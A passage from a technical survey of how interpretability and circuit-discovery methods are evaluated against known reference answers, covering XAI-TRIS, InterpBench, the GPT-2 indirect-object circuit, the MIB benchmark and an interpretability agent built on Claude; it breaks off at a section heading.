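In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the tests to neural networks. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures, each made of four blocks, on 64-by-64-pixel images. In two of the four tasks, the label determines which figure appears, and each figure has a fixed position. In the third, the figures move and rotate. In the fourth, every image contains both figures, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the label depends on whether their signs match (an XOR rule).

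The reference answer consists of the figures' pixels. In the two tasks with a single figure in a fixed place, it also includes the position of the missing figure, as in the watermark tests of Zhou and colleagues. The XOR task again shows the limits of the statistical requirement. No single pixel in that task is associated with the label, but the benchmark counts the figures' pixels as important because the designers built the label from them.

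The researchers created suppressors by smoothing the background noise so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other. A background pixel next to a figure then contains information about the noise on the figure, which a network can use to remove that noise. They compared 16 attribution methods on three types of classifier, with smoothed noise, unsmoothed noise and photographs as backgrounds.

No method was best in every case, and smoothing the background usually lowered scores. *XAI-TRIS* attributes the drop to suppressors, which is plausible but not established. In three of the four tasks, the figures also had a weaker signal on smoothed backgrounds than on unsmoothed ones, which alone could have lowered the scores. *XAI-TRIS* did not check whether the networks used the background pixels. If they did, some of the attribution it marks as false was faithful.

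A Laplace filter, which marks edges in an image without using the model, beat nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds when the figures moved or followed the XOR rule. Like PageRank on the older graph benchmarks, it shows that a method can score well by finding whatever stands out in the input.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained three groups of networks on photographs of cats and dogs. For the first group, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a watermark. For the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and for the third, none did. The first group came to rely on the watermark. The group's area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on images like its training data, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The second group scored 0.89 in both conditions.

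The attributions barely reflected this difference. Across five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much attribution the watermark's area received. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3 per cent. Networks that had never seen a watermark performed slightly worse when one appeared, so some attribution to it may have been correct. But under any meaning of "important", networks that relied heavily on the watermark should have received clearly different explanations from networks that did not.

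### Many circuits for one logic gate

Disputes about suppressors concern which inputs belong in the reference answer. When the reference answer is a circuit, people can agree about the inputs and still disagree about the circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logic gates. The networks were small enough that the researchers could check every candidate explanation and did not need a search method that might miss some. They tried two common strategies. The first looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then works out what each part does. The second starts with an algorithm that could compute the gate, then looks for groups of neurons that behave like its steps.

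The first strategy found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of a network trained on XOR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second strategy found 159 perfect ways to map an algorithm onto the network. Each mapping passed an intervention test, in which researchers change a step of the algorithm and the matching neurons, then check that the algorithm and the network give the same output.

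A single neuron can be ambiguous even in such a small network. Suppose a neuron adds the gate's two inputs, so it takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. The neuron computes OR if we count any value of at least 1 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an even simpler network to show how several circuits can pass the same test. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to 0 and check whether the output is still correct. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both units all pass, because either unit is enough to produce the correct output.

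Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the circuit containing only A and the one containing only B. No simplicity rule can break the tie, because the two units are interchangeable, but interventions can rule out both circuits. If X is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B predicts 0, because it doesn't include A. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

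A 2026 series of blog posts, *Which Circuit is it?*, looked for interventions that would show which circuit best explains a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several of the network's circuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs or multiplying them by a constant did not show which was best. In the third post, *poking and editing the circuits*, comparing outputs did not separate the top two candidates. Some circuits matched the network on one range of inputs but diverged from it on another. When the network was trained with almost no noise, one circuit held up better under noise and a different one did better on inputs far from the training data.

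Looking inside the network helped more. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, reports that interventions could help show which circuit was the better explanation. It then treats the whole circuit as one component and the rest of the network as another, and examines what would have happened if one of them had behaved differently. These counterfactual tests separated the candidates better still, but the conclusions depended on the causal framework they assumed. If a gate with four possible inputs takes this much work, a circuit in a large language model that only reproduces the right outputs is weak evidence of how the model works.

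### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

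The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, a simplified model of the network fitted to answer certain questions about it. Researchers should therefore state which questions they want answered, which forms of explanation they will consider and how they measure error. They should also report how much the result varies, for example between training runs or datasets, and which other explanations fit equally well. In the example of A and B, a researcher who asks only about ordinary outputs should report all three circuits.

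They should also test the explanation against alternatives, the simplest of which is a network with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random ones, then counts the number k of random networks whose explanations score at least as well. The p-value, which is small when random networks seldom match the trained one, is

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

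If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so even a test this small can be useful.

The paper applies this to probes on BERT. At every layer, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but their results didn't differ significantly from those of probes on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

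In a third test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and they still explained about 38 per cent after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the final layers. Much of the geography that the probe recovered was therefore already present in the embeddings, and the later layers added some. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited all of it to the later layers.

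Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested them on Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, the patterns extracted from random and trained networks got similar interpretability scores, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

If a probe does no better on the trained network than on a random one, its accuracy is no evidence that training put the information there. The trained network may still contain the information, since random layers can pass on what was already in the input. Narrower controls include randomising a single block, which tests whether that block matters, and using a partly trained copy, which shows how far the result depends on later training.

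Comparison with random networks is a good check for false discoveries, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that are both better than chance. In the network with units A and B, the circuit containing only A and the one containing only B would pass equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar and recommends richer interventions to distinguish such explanations, but notes that nobody knows in advance which interventions will work in a large network.

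### Whether there has to be one right answer

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets people predict or control the network. Haufe and colleagues likewise argue that a regulator checking for discrimination, a doctor looking for misleading features and a developer removing unused inputs need different answers from the same model.

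*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network has no single correct explanation independent of a purpose. Once researchers have chosen the questions an explanation should answer, how well it answers them is a matter of fact. The paper also considers the opposing, realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm. A realist still needs evidence that rules out the other candidate algorithms, so the practical requirement is the same under both views.

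The pragmatic reply is correct but incomplete, because an explanation that is valid for one purpose can fail badly at another. Knowing about A is enough to predict the output of the network with units A and B on ordinary inputs. But disabling A would not stop the network from outputting 1, because B would still produce that output. Stopping it requires knowing the circuit that includes both units.

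A benchmark that scores circuits therefore has to either specify what the circuit is for or fix the circuit during training so that the network contains only one.

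## InterpBench: transformers trained to run a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Every weight comes from the program, so the network's circuit is fixed in advance and the program is a complete reference answer.

The two main kinds of component in a transformer are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Both read from and add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that acts as the network's working memory. The compiler accepts programs in a small language called RASP. It turns instructions that change each value separately into MLP layers, and instructions that select positions and average their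 values into attention heads.

### A compiled program

One of the example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first step marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
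| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, one MLP layer makes the marks and one attention head computes the fraction from them. The residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one stores the mark and one stores the fraction. The network also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, because the two kinds of layer have to alternate. A circuit discovery method should return only the two working components.

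Finding a circuit in a compiled transformer is much easier than finding one in an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero. Each variable also has its own part of the residual stream, whereas ordinary networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A method could do well on a compiled network just by looking for nonzero values. Lindner and colleagues accept this and describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. They add that some methods might fail these tests because they depend on properties that only real models have.

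They also tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The fraction program still worked with 6 numbers per position instead of 14. A compressed sorting program also sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer produced the same activations as the original's. The original had recorded each token's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of how the compressed network sorted.

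### Training by swapping activations

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to follow the compiled one step by step. They start from interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* to give a network a chosen internal structure.

The designer first assigns each variable in the program to particular components of the network. Training then uses two inputs at a time, a base b and a source s. The program runs on the base, except that one variable V takes the value it would have on the source. The network also runs on the base, with the components assigned to V taking their activations from the source. The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are, over many pairs of inputs:

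loss = sum over b and s of the difference between (program on b, with V from s) and (network on b, with V's components from s)

To reduce this loss, the network's components have to affect its output in the same way that the variable affects the program's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network for the logic gate AND, which should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. It has two internal units, one assigned to each input:

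first unit = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input

second unit = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network outputs 1 if the units add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.05 when both inputs are 1, and to at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four possible inputs.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). If the first unit represented the first input, replacing its value with its value on the source would give the AND of 1 and 1, so the output should be 1. But the first unit is 0.45 on the source and the second is 0.5 on the base. They add to 0.95, and the network outputs 0. It gives the wrong output on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 per cent. A single training update raised this to 100 per cent and left the ordinary outputs unchanged.

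### A shortcut inside the network

Interchange intervention training only ever swaps components that the designer has assigned to a variable. Gupta and colleagues show why this is a problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2. It has three units, and only one of them belongs to the intended circuit. Suppose that training produces the following units, and that the output is their sum:

A = x (in the circuit)

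B = 2 × A (outside the circuit)

C = 2 (outside the circuit)

If x is 4, the output is 4 + 8 + 2 = 14, which is correct. If we replace A with its value for x = 1, B changes to 2 and the output is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The program gives the same answer, since 3 × 1 + 2 = 5. The two match for every pair of inputs, so the loss is zero, although B does part of the multiplication. If we run the network on 4 again and replace only B with its value for x = 1, the output falls from 14 to 8.

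The network has learned a shortcut that its training cannot detect. A circuit discovery method would be correct to include B, but B would count as an error when scored against the answer key.

Geiger and colleagues prove that when the loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the program correctly predict the effects of the matching interventions on the network. In a later post about the benchmark, also titled *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta objects that the proof considers only interventions on the assigned components. The formal definition cited in the proof also covers interventions on unassigned components, and a network like the one above does not satisfy it.

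Strict interchange intervention training closes this gap with a second loss, which penalises any change in the output when a component outside the circuit takes its activation from another input:

strictness loss = sum over b and s of the difference between (correct output on b) and (network on b, with a component outside the circuit from s)

In the example, swapping B changes the output from 14 to 8, so the strictness loss pushes the network towards computing all of 3x in A. C incurs no penalty because it is 2 on every input, so swapping it does not change the output. A third loss compares the network's ordinary outputs with the correct answers. Gupta's post mentions other possible fixes, such as freezing the weights outside the circuit, but none worked as well.

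### The 86 models

Gupta and colleagues used this method to train 85 transformers on RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a set of 121 programs, also written by GPT-4. The tasks include removing consecutive duplicates from a sequence, detecting spam from keywords and checking whether a series of numbers is rising or falling.

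Compiled transformers usually have only one or two attention heads per layer. The trained versions have up to four, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. The researchers chose at random which heads to assign to the program.

The last model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, is standard in circuit research. The model's circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2. One part detects the repeated name, and a second passes this information to a third, which raises the scores of all the other names.

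The paper's experiments use 16 of the program models, and some also use the indirect-object model. The researchers trained the 16 until they reached 100 per cent on both interchange intervention accuracy and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Many of the other 69 models fall slightly short, at about 99.9 per cent.

In models trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects on the output. In the 16 models trained with it, swapping any one of these components changed at most 9 per cent of the outputs, and in most of the models it changed none.

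The weights also look much more like those of an ordinary network. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one.

### How the methods search for circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods:

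- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, testing each connection by intervention and removing it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many.
- Edgewise subnetwork probing does the same for the connections between components.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, then removes those with low scores.
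- EAP with integrated gradients improves this estimate by averaging gradients, as the attribution method Integrated Gradients does.

EAP quickly approximates what ACDC measures directly. Suppose a connection carries 5 on one input and 3 on another, and the gradient is 0.2. EAP estimates that replacing the 5 with the 3 would change the output by (3 − 5) × 0.2 = −0.4, without carrying out the swap.

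The researchers varied how aggressively each method removed parts of the network and calculated the area under the ROC curve for the connections it kept. They compared the methods' scores across the 16 models. The effect size in the table is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

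| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the original version of subnetwork probing. In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, subnetwork probing did about as well as ACDC. Some of the new gap may come from how subnetwork probing was scored. The method selects components, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as part of its circuit whenever it kept the components at both ends. It therefore could not reject an unused connection between two components that the true circuit uses.

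The other two results are less convincing. The paper concludes that ACDC is significantly better than edgewise subnetwork probing but indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients, yet the effect size is slightly larger for the second comparison. Both effect sizes are below 0.56, the paper's cutoff for a small effect. The paper compares ten pairs of methods, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below 0.005. The p-value for ACDC against edgewise subnetwork probing is 0.028, well above that. The p-value of 0.099 for ACDC against EAP with integrated gradients doesn't show that those two methods are equally good either, especially with only 16 models.

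The area under the ROC curve also does not show what kinds of errors the methods make. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ran EAP, EAP with integrated gradients and a new method called CircuitLasso on 16 InterpBench models, and counted the errors in the circuits they returned. Between 72 and 81 per cent of the errors were true connections that the methods had missed. CircuitLasso made the same number of errors as EAP with integrated gradients on 11 of the 16 models.

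### Whether the program is the ground truth

All these scores depend on the answer key being right. Training used activations from other inputs as replacements, so Gupta and colleagues checked the models with two other kinds of replacement. One was mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over the dataset. Replacing components outside the circuit this way, one at a time, still had almost no effect.

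Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. In this test, some components outside the circuit had large effects. In one model, which calculates the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets, half of the components outside the circuit changed at least 75 per cent of the outputs when set to zero.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but reply that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. Unit C in the 3x + 2 example shows that a component can have a large effect under zero ablation without doing any of the calculation. Setting C to zero makes every output wrong by 2, although C contains no information about x. Whether C belongs in the reference answer depends on whether the circuit should include everything the output needs or only the parts that process the input.

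Another of their results is harder to dismiss. When they replaced every component outside the circuit with its average at once, two of the 16 models still got everything right, but several got much worse. Accuracy was 63 per cent for a model that only had to copy its input, and zero for the fraction model. The fraction model's outputs counted as wrong if they moved by 0.05 or more, which is strict. But even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is loose for answers between 0 and 1, it got only 84 per cent right.

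The paper responds that replacing many components at once can push activations far outside their normal range, and that realistic models would have the same problem. This only partly answers the objection. A component like C, which has the same value on every input, always equals its average, so replacing it with that average would change nothing. The components outside these circuits probably vary with the input, in ways that matter when they are replaced together but not one at a time.

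The original strictness loss could not prevent this, because it swapped only one outside component at a time. If two components held the same information, either could compensate when the other was swapped. For the 69 later models, the researchers gave each outside component a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, and swapped all the chosen ones together.

The change seems to have helped. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested ten InterpBench models, none of them among the original 16. They kept the reference circuit and replaced the signals from everything else with activations from other inputs. The circuits gave the same answers as the full models 97.33 to 100 per cent of the time. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the replacements were different and the ten models did only classification tasks. Geng and colleagues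 then used these models to show that a standard faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher.

They also found that keeping only the connections listed in the answer key could leave out contributions from the circuit's components, so they kept every outgoing connection from those components. This matters because InterpBench scores methods on connections. Its training swaps whole components, so the list of components is more reliable than the list of connections. Some of the connections that methods "missed" may be ones the compiled program needs but the trained network doesn't use.

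The answer key is coarser than the methods in another way. ACDC and the other methods can identify separate parts of an attention head, but training controlled only the head as a whole. If a method returns any part of a head, InterpBench counts the entire head as found.

### Small gradients and single tasks

EAP's poor result may be due more to these models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect accuracy on every measure. EAP multiplies by the gradient, so its estimates become unreliable when the gradient is close to zero. Subnetwork probing also relies on gradients to learn what to keep.

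InterpBench counters that small gradients did not seem to harm EAP with integrated gradients. But that version averages gradients, which is meant to cope with ones that have almost vanished, so its result doesn't show that plain EAP would do as badly on a network with ordinary gradients. Other researchers had already reported problems with EAP, but InterpBench cannot show how much of plain EAP's low score is due to those problems.

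InterpBench is also limited because each model performs only one small task. A language model contains many circuits that may share components, and separating them is a large part of the difficulty of interpreting it. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because models with such small tasks have too few features for the results to mean much.

The InterpBench paper argues that the benchmark is still useful as a worst-case test, since a method that cannot find the circuit in such a small model will not give faithful results on a leading language model. This argument works only if the small models are easier in every way that matters to the method, and they may be harder for methods that rely on gradients. A good score is also limited evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally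 trained transformers.

### Learning from the answer keys

Models with known circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) treated each transformer as a graph, with its components as nodes. They trained a graph neural network on 25 models with known circuits, then tested whether it could find the circuits in 16 others. To get enough examples, they applied strict interchange intervention training to 30 more candidates from TracrBench, but only 8 passed their checks.

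The graph network's median area under the ROC curve on the 16 unseen models was 0.946. It fell to 0.926 when the researchers removed the links that let information pass between neighbouring parts of the graph. Their adaptation of PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph networks, scored 0.950, but it has to be fitted separately to each transformer.

A method that learns from answer keys might learn to recognise side effects of how the models were made. According to Gupta's post, the strictness loss drastically shrank the activations of some components outside the circuit. Unused components would not stand out this way in an ordinary network. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind and recommend testing on larger, real models.

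### The cost of larger models

Gupta's post calls the whole approach elegant but "completely useless" because it doesn't scale. The team took a long time to get it working even on compiled programs. More realistic models would need superposition added artificially. The number of possible interventions also grows exponentially, so 20 components outside the circuit already give more than a million combinations to swap.

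The verdict is too harsh about comparing methods, since other researchers have continued to use the benchmark for that. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, adopted the same training to calculate precision and recall against a known circuit. However, the training time for *MIB* supports the complaint about scale. Most of the original models took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics processor, while one indirect-object model for *MIB* took 70 hours on an H100, a much more powerful processor, even though it had only six layers and 64 numbers per position in its residual stream.

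## Published circuits used as reference answers

So far, researchers have trained known circuits only into small networks. For models trained on ordinary text, they often use other people's published circuits as reference answers instead. These circuits are themselves explanations, so they may be wrong or incomplete.

### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the best-known of these circuits in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works roughly by finding all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left, "Mary". It uses 26 attention heads in seven groups.

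| Group | Acts at | Reads mainly from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | Steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
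| Name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | varies | Take over if the name mover heads are removed |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal each head sends along a particular route with the signal the same head produces on a sentence containing three unrelated names. This showed which heads affected the output directly, and then which earlier heads those heads depended on.

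"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested the heads' proposed roles. If name mover heads copy whatever name they read, then giving them any name should raise that name's output score. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

### What the circuit leaves out

On average, GPT-2's raw score for the right name was 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, 87 per cent of this gap remained. But when they removed all the name mover heads at once, the gap shrank by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. A circuit can reproduce the output while missing components that do the same job as the ones it includes, as with units A and B in the toy network discussed earlier.

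Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike. They behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original gap.

The researchers also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its gap differed from the full model's by 0.1, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46. Choosing by this score alone would therefore favor the smaller circuit, even though it is the less complete explanation.

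The circuit did lead to one successful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of John, so that both names appeared twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the figure to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

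"Interpretability in the Wild" does not investigate the MLP layers, even though the model fails when all of them after the first are removed. It also omits some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, for lack of time.

Later researchers used the circuit as a reference answer anyway, partly because few alternatives exist for models trained on ordinary text. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task because the answer is a single word, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and published findings are available for comparison. A method scored against the circuit can lose marks for finding a real component that the original researchers missed.

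### Scoring circuits by their behaviour

A benchmark can avoid this problem by scoring how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. One of *MIB*'s two tracks does this for GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

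For each circuit, the benchmark compares the score of the right answer with the score of the answer that would be right for an altered prompt. The difference between them is the gap in this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's gap − empty circuit's gap) ÷ (full model's gap − empty circuit's gap)

The empty circuit is the model with every component replaced. If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Leaving out components that reduce the gap, such as the negative name mover heads, can raise faithfulness above 1. If the circuit's gap rises to 5, faithfulness is 1.25.

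A circuit can do the task more strongly than the full model, which gives it a faithfulness above 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose, so the benchmark has two measures. Both use a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so circuits that do the task more strongly than the model score higher. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so a faithfulness of 1.25 counts against a circuit as much as one of 0.75. The distance is the better measure of an explanation, because a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something the model does.

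Neither measure compares a circuit with a known answer. The benchmark makes that comparison for only one model, a small transformer trained by InterpBench's method to implement a known indirect-object circuit. For this model, it reports the area under the ROC curve over the connections.

| Method | Known circuit: area under ROC curve (higher is better) | GPT-2, names task: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, names task: distance (lower is better) |
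|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, replacing from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

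EAP with integrated gradients has two versions, one that alters the inputs and one that alters the activations. The inputs version did best on average across the benchmark, but five other methods beat it on the known circuit. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for similar activations and does not intervene, tied with the inputs version on the known circuit, but its circuits reproduced the behaviour of GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 poorly.

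The answer key may partly explain these results, since InterpBench's lists of connections are less reliable than its lists of components. The answer key also covers just one model, and exact patching was so slow that the benchmark's designers ran it on fewer examples. Still, these results give no reason to assume that the circuits that best reproduce a model's behaviour are the most accurate.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition based on the benchmark. Some entrants combined the scores of several methods, and others dropped connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. Both approaches did well, but there was no clear winner, and the published results include no score for any new method on the known circuit. The results also show how far the two measures can diverge. On the names task, EAP with integrated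 gradients had a performance ratio of 3.20 for Gemma-2, so on average the circuits it found favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did.

### Looking for a variable that may not exist

The other track of *MIB* tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the 1 carried in an addition. It scores an answer with the same kind of swap as interchange intervention training. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, and 30 + 47 does not. If the method has found the right part of the activations, replacing that part during the first sum with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

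Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall. It uses the proposed algorithm to learn which directions in the activations hold each variable. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the raw activations. The results on the multiple-choice questions gave strong evidence that the models first work out the position of the right answer and then retrieve its letter.

On addition, DAS averaged 54 per cent for Llama-3.1 and 31 per cent for Gemma-2, which was no better than chance. The benchmark's designers suggest that these models may not have a variable for the carried 1. Claude also did not seem to carry the 1 when Anthropic traced its addition. If the variable doesn't exist, even a perfect method would fail to find it, so a low score here doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed.

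High scores can mislead too. In the competition, methods that transformed the activations non-linearly scored much higher than DAS. For the variable that records a city's continent in Llama-3.1, one of them raised the average score from 75 to 84 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that methods this flexible can find variables the model doesn't have, because the method may learn to compute them itself.

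### Agents that explain published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a system, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that tries to work out what each component of a published circuit does. The researchers give it the circuit's components and 20 prompts. For each component, the agent studies the results so far, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can use the logit lens, patch activations, see which positions a head reads from and write its own prompts. Claude then groups the components by function.

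The researchers tested the agent on six published analyses. Two covered indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others covered comparing years and completing acronyms in GPT-2 small, naming an object's colour in GPT-2 medium, and tracking which box holds which object in LLaMA-7B. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a human explanation.

The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments. When the researchers looked more closely, they found problems with both the reference answers and the agent.

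Some expert labels did not match how the heads behaved, so an agent that described those heads correctly could lose marks. The published analysis of Pythia-160M calls head 2.6 a previous token head, but when the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head gave most weight to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. On the box-tracking task, several heads that the original analysis describes as fetching an object's name did not do so consistently.

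Claude had also memorised the GPT-2 circuit. When asked about it without running any experiments, Claude correctly listed heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers and 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 as S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. A reader could easily have missed Claude's memorisation, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. For the box-tracking task, Claude could also guess an algorithm much like the published one.

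To find out how much memory contributed, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled copies. Accuracy changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mix, and then fell substantially. The system therefore needed the experiments, but perhaps only to match each head to a remembered role.

#### Swapping heads to test the groups

The researchers propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where each head reads from, then separately the weights that determine what it writes, and used the average change in the output as the distance between the two heads. For each head, they then calculated a silhouette score:

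silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

For the GPT-2 names circuit, the published grouping averaged 0.21, the agent's groupings 0.03 and random groupings −0.28. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the published grouping 0.16. The test addresses memorisation, because reciting the published groups raises the score only if the heads in each group are interchangeable. But it scores only the groups, so a system that grouped the right heads but misdescribed what they do would get the same score as one that described them correctly.

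### Agents on circuits with known programs

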